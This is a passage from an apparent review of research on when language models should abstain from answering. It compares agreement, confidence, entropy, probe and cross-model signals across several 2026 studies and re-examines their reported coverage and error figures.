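At every level of risk, adding the unanimity requirement makes the system answer fewer questions. Unanimous answers have a lower error rate, but the requirement also excludes many confident, correct answers.

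In the same data, confidence does better than agreement at equal coverage. A system that ignored confidence and answered the whole unanimous group would cover about 40% of questions, with a selective risk between 40% and 45%. That is lower than the 52% risk of answering everything, so agreement is informative, but ranking by confidence gives a risk of 30% at the same coverage. Agreement would still be useful if the provider hid the model's confidence. Khan and Fu did not test a score that combined the two, but it might do better than either, since they found that agreement and confidence rank questions differently.

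Agreement was less useful on AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool such models. At a selective risk of 30%, BLIP's coverage was 9% over all questions and only 4% within the unanimous group. That group held about a sixth of the questions, so 4% of it is less than 1% of the dataset. ALBEF, another small model, had higher coverage within the group (12%) than over all questions (7%), but 12% of the group is only about 2% of the dataset.

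### Adding an "I don't know" option

In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested a rule that needs only two prompts. The system asks a multiple-choice question with its four original options, then asks it again with "I don't know" inserted at a random position. If the model picks the same option both times, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

The tests covered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, with 100 questions for each combination of model and dataset. With abstention, the share of questions that got a wrong answer fell from 40.3% to 20.1%. Composite risk, which also counts questions that lose a right answer because the system abstains, fell from 40.3% to 29.4%.

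The paper compares Second Guess with two other rules. In self-evaluation, the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is correct. Under the entropy rule, the model abstains if the entropy of its probabilities for a single answer is more than one standard deviation above the dataset's average. The table gives coverage calculated from the paper's detailed results and adds a rule that withholds answers at random.

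| Rule | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Withheld answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 100% | 40.3% | 40.3% | none withheld |
| Self-evaluation | 87% | 37.6% | 32.6% | about 56% |
| Entropy | 87% | 36.7% | 32.0% | 64% |
| Second Guess | 71% | 28.5% | 20.1% | 68% |
| Random withholding | 71% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 40% |

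Second Guess abstained more than twice as often as the other two rules in the paper, which accounts for much of its lead. Withholding the same share of answers at random would have cut wrong answers from 40.3% to 28.4% of all questions, which is more than half of the reported reduction.

Second Guess probably still did better than the entropy rule. To reach the same coverage, the entropy rule would have had to withhold another 266 of the 1,600 answers. If 64% of those were wrong, as with the answers it had already withheld, its selective risk would have fallen to about 30%. If they were wrong only as often as the other answers it had kept, the risk would have stayed at 37%. Second Guess had a risk of 28.5%, so its advantage at equal coverage was probably between two and eight points, and an advantage at the low end of that range could be due to chance.

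The paper reports that self-evaluation reduced composite risk by 7.7 points, but the composite risk it lists for self-evaluation equals the rate of wrong answers in every row. The definition of composite risk also counts right answers that were withheld, and self-evaluation withheld some. Including them reduces the gain to about 2 points.

Second Guess reduced composite risk less for more accurate models. The reduction was about 4.7 points smaller for every additional 10 points of accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered 86% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, and there the rule withheld three wrong answers and three right ones, which produced no gain.

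Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. Composite risk falls whenever more wrong answers than right ones are withheld, so if a model is usually wrong, even random withholding reduces it. Llama 3.1 8B was right on only 32% of graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA. Second Guess withheld 46 of the model's 100 answers, 36 wrong and 10 right, so composite risk fell by 26 points. Withholding 46 answers at random would have reduced it by about 17.

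The "I don't know" option may have contributed little. Of the 471 answers that changed, only 32 changed to "I don't know", and the rest changed to another original option. The rule therefore works mostly by testing agreement across two slightly different prompts. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not compare it with repeating the original prompt or reordering its options, either of which might catch many of the same errors with the same number of calls. The models answered with only an option letter, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

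### Requiring stable decisions

In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested a unanimity rule on simulated job interviews. GPT-5.4-mini wrote three versions of each candidate's answer, in different styles but meant to contain the same evidence. A language model assessed the answers, and fixed rules turned its assessments into a recommendation to advance the candidate, not advance them, or defer the decision. The unanimity rule allowed a recommendation only if all three versions led to the same one.

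On 216 test answers, the rule withheld 11 recommendations that the system would otherwise have made, and ten of those agreed with the reference judgments. Coverage fell from 90% to 85%, while the share of recommendations that disagreed with the references fell only from 4.1% to 3.8%. These published percentages imply that disagreements fell from eight of 195 recommendations to seven of 184. Withholding 11 recommendations at random would have removed about half a disagreement on average, so removing one is little evidence that the rule works.

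Alsayed notes that one unresolved version can block recommendations for the other two, even correct ones. The test is also weak evidence about real hiring, because the answers were synthetic and the reference judgments came from AI-assisted annotation.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a rule that averages three scores: agreement among three resampled answers, similarity between the answers to the original question and to a paraphrase of it, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. The system abstains if the average is below 0.45. The test had 50 questions in five groups of ten, and the models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

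The rule let the system answer every answerable question but failed when two supplied sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini should have abstained on all ten of these questions, but the system answered seven. The model had consistently followed one source, so its answers were stable and shared words with the text. Telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better. With that instruction alone, neither model answered any question it should have declined, though each declined one of the ten answerable ones.

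In another test, with 100 questions and no supplied text, the rule abstained on 98% to 100% of them. But Hintsanen counted every answer as an error, even if it was true, so a system that never answered would have scored 100%.

### Repeating one prompt

Tests of resampling offer a useful comparison, since they use the same kind of rule without rewording. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 520 combinations of prompt and model. They took the most common answer and measured the entropy of the five. The published totals give these error rates:

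| Agreement among five answers | Combinations | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five match | 421 | 9.5% |
| Four match | about 69 | about 54% |
| Fewer than four match | about 30 | about 80% |

Abstaining unless all five answers matched left the model answering 81% of the questions (its coverage) and getting 9.5% of those wrong (its selective risk), compared with 19% when it answered everything. When only one answer differed, the majority answer was wrong more than half the time. Requiring agreement could not lower the risk further, because all five answers matched but were wrong on 40 questions.

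These results depend heavily on one kind of task, instructions such as listing three colours in a given format. Thirty of the prompts were instructions, fifty were school mathematics problems and fifty were multiple-choice questions. A program checked whether each response to an instruction obeyed the format, and Arana and colleagues treated "obeyed" or "did not obey" as the answer. A system with such a program could check the response directly and would not need agreement.

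The AUROC was 96% for the instructions, but only 68% for mathematics and 66% for multiple choice. An AUROC of 96% means that there was some disagreement between answers for at least 28 of the 30 errors on instructions. The rule caught 61 errors in total, so it caught at most 33 of the 71 errors in mathematics and multiple choice, which is less than half.

When the model's answers disagreed, Arana and colleagues also asked it again with an instruction to reason step by step. They report that this raised overall accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. That gain would require the new answers to be right in all 99 cases, which seems unlikely.

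Agreement did much worse on a harder task. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) had GPT-4o mini turn 800 questions into SQL database queries, with eight samples per question. The most common query returned the right result for 45% of the questions. Richardson chose thresholds on half the questions and tested them on the other half. With a 20% limit on selective risk, a system using agreement could answer only 1% of the questions, compared with 9% for a system that had GPT-4o judge each query and 21% for one with a classifier trained on labelled queries.

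The judge and the classifier use information that a count of matching queries leaves out. Eight identical queries may all apply the wrong filter, and a judge given both the question and the query may detect the error. The classifier's AUROC, however, was 77% on databases like those in its training data but 66% on new ones, so a developer would probably need labelled queries for each new database.

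### Strict error limits

A score with a good AUROC can still fail when the permitted error rate is low. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tested this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), using four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of general and medical questions. They set a threshold on one group of questions to meet a target risk between 5% and 30%, then measured the actual selective risk on another group.

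With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based rules could not bring the risk below 15% unless the model abstained on almost every question. When the target was below 15%, the actual risk was well above the target. The obstacle for semantic entropy is again the errors that the model repeats in every sample.

Two abstention signals can have the same AUROC but differ in how closely the actual risk matches the target. Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a probe trained on the model's internal states, using Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA. Both had an AUROC of 75%, but the actual risk missed the target by an average of 22 percentage points with semantic entropy and 7 with the probe. The 22-point figure is very uncertain.

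They then combined each entropy measure with the probe using logistic regression, and concluded that this generally improves selective prediction. The evidence is clearest for measures that take little compute, such as the answer's log probability. For semantic entropy, the combined score gave a better risk-coverage curve in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but came closer to the target risk in only five. It reduced the average gap from the target from 22 points to 6 for Gemma on TriviaQA, but raised it from 20 points to 53 for Ministral on MedicalQA, a set of hard medical questions.

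Some of these differences may be noise, because each test set had only 150 questions. The targets were also very ambitious for MedicalQA, where the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time. A probe has little to learn from when right answers are so rare. It also requires labelled questions and access to the model's internal states.

A second model can supply the missing information without labels. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared disagreement between two models with the answering model's own entropy, averaging over 15 pairs of models. When both methods answered the same share of questions, abstaining on disagreement gave higher accuracy on both MMLU and GSM8K. The advantage was larger on MMLU's exam questions than on GSM8K's math problems.

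### Current frontier models

No published study seems to have tested abstention based on agreement across prompts on the frontier models of late 2026. The closest studies measure how consistent somewhat older models are, or test abstention with other signals.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, on paraphrases they had checked for equivalence. For some models and datasets, up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases led to conflicting results, even without random sampling. A rule requiring unanimity would therefore abstain on nearly half of the questions in the worst case. The researchers did not measure whether unanimous answers were right more often than the others, so the study can't show whether those abstentions would be worthwhile.

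Newer models may change their answers less often when a prompt is reworded. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on both versions of a moral scenario in at least nine of ten reworded pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and moral verdicts may behave differently from factual answers. If models are as consistent on factual questions, a rule based on disagreement would rarely lead them to abstain.

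*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) tested selective prediction on recent models, using their confidence signals instead of agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% on which it was most confident. For GPT-5.4, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence did not help choose which questions to answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% on all questions to 55.1% on its most confident 30%. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they support abstention, so a developer can't assume that a rule tested on one model will work on another.
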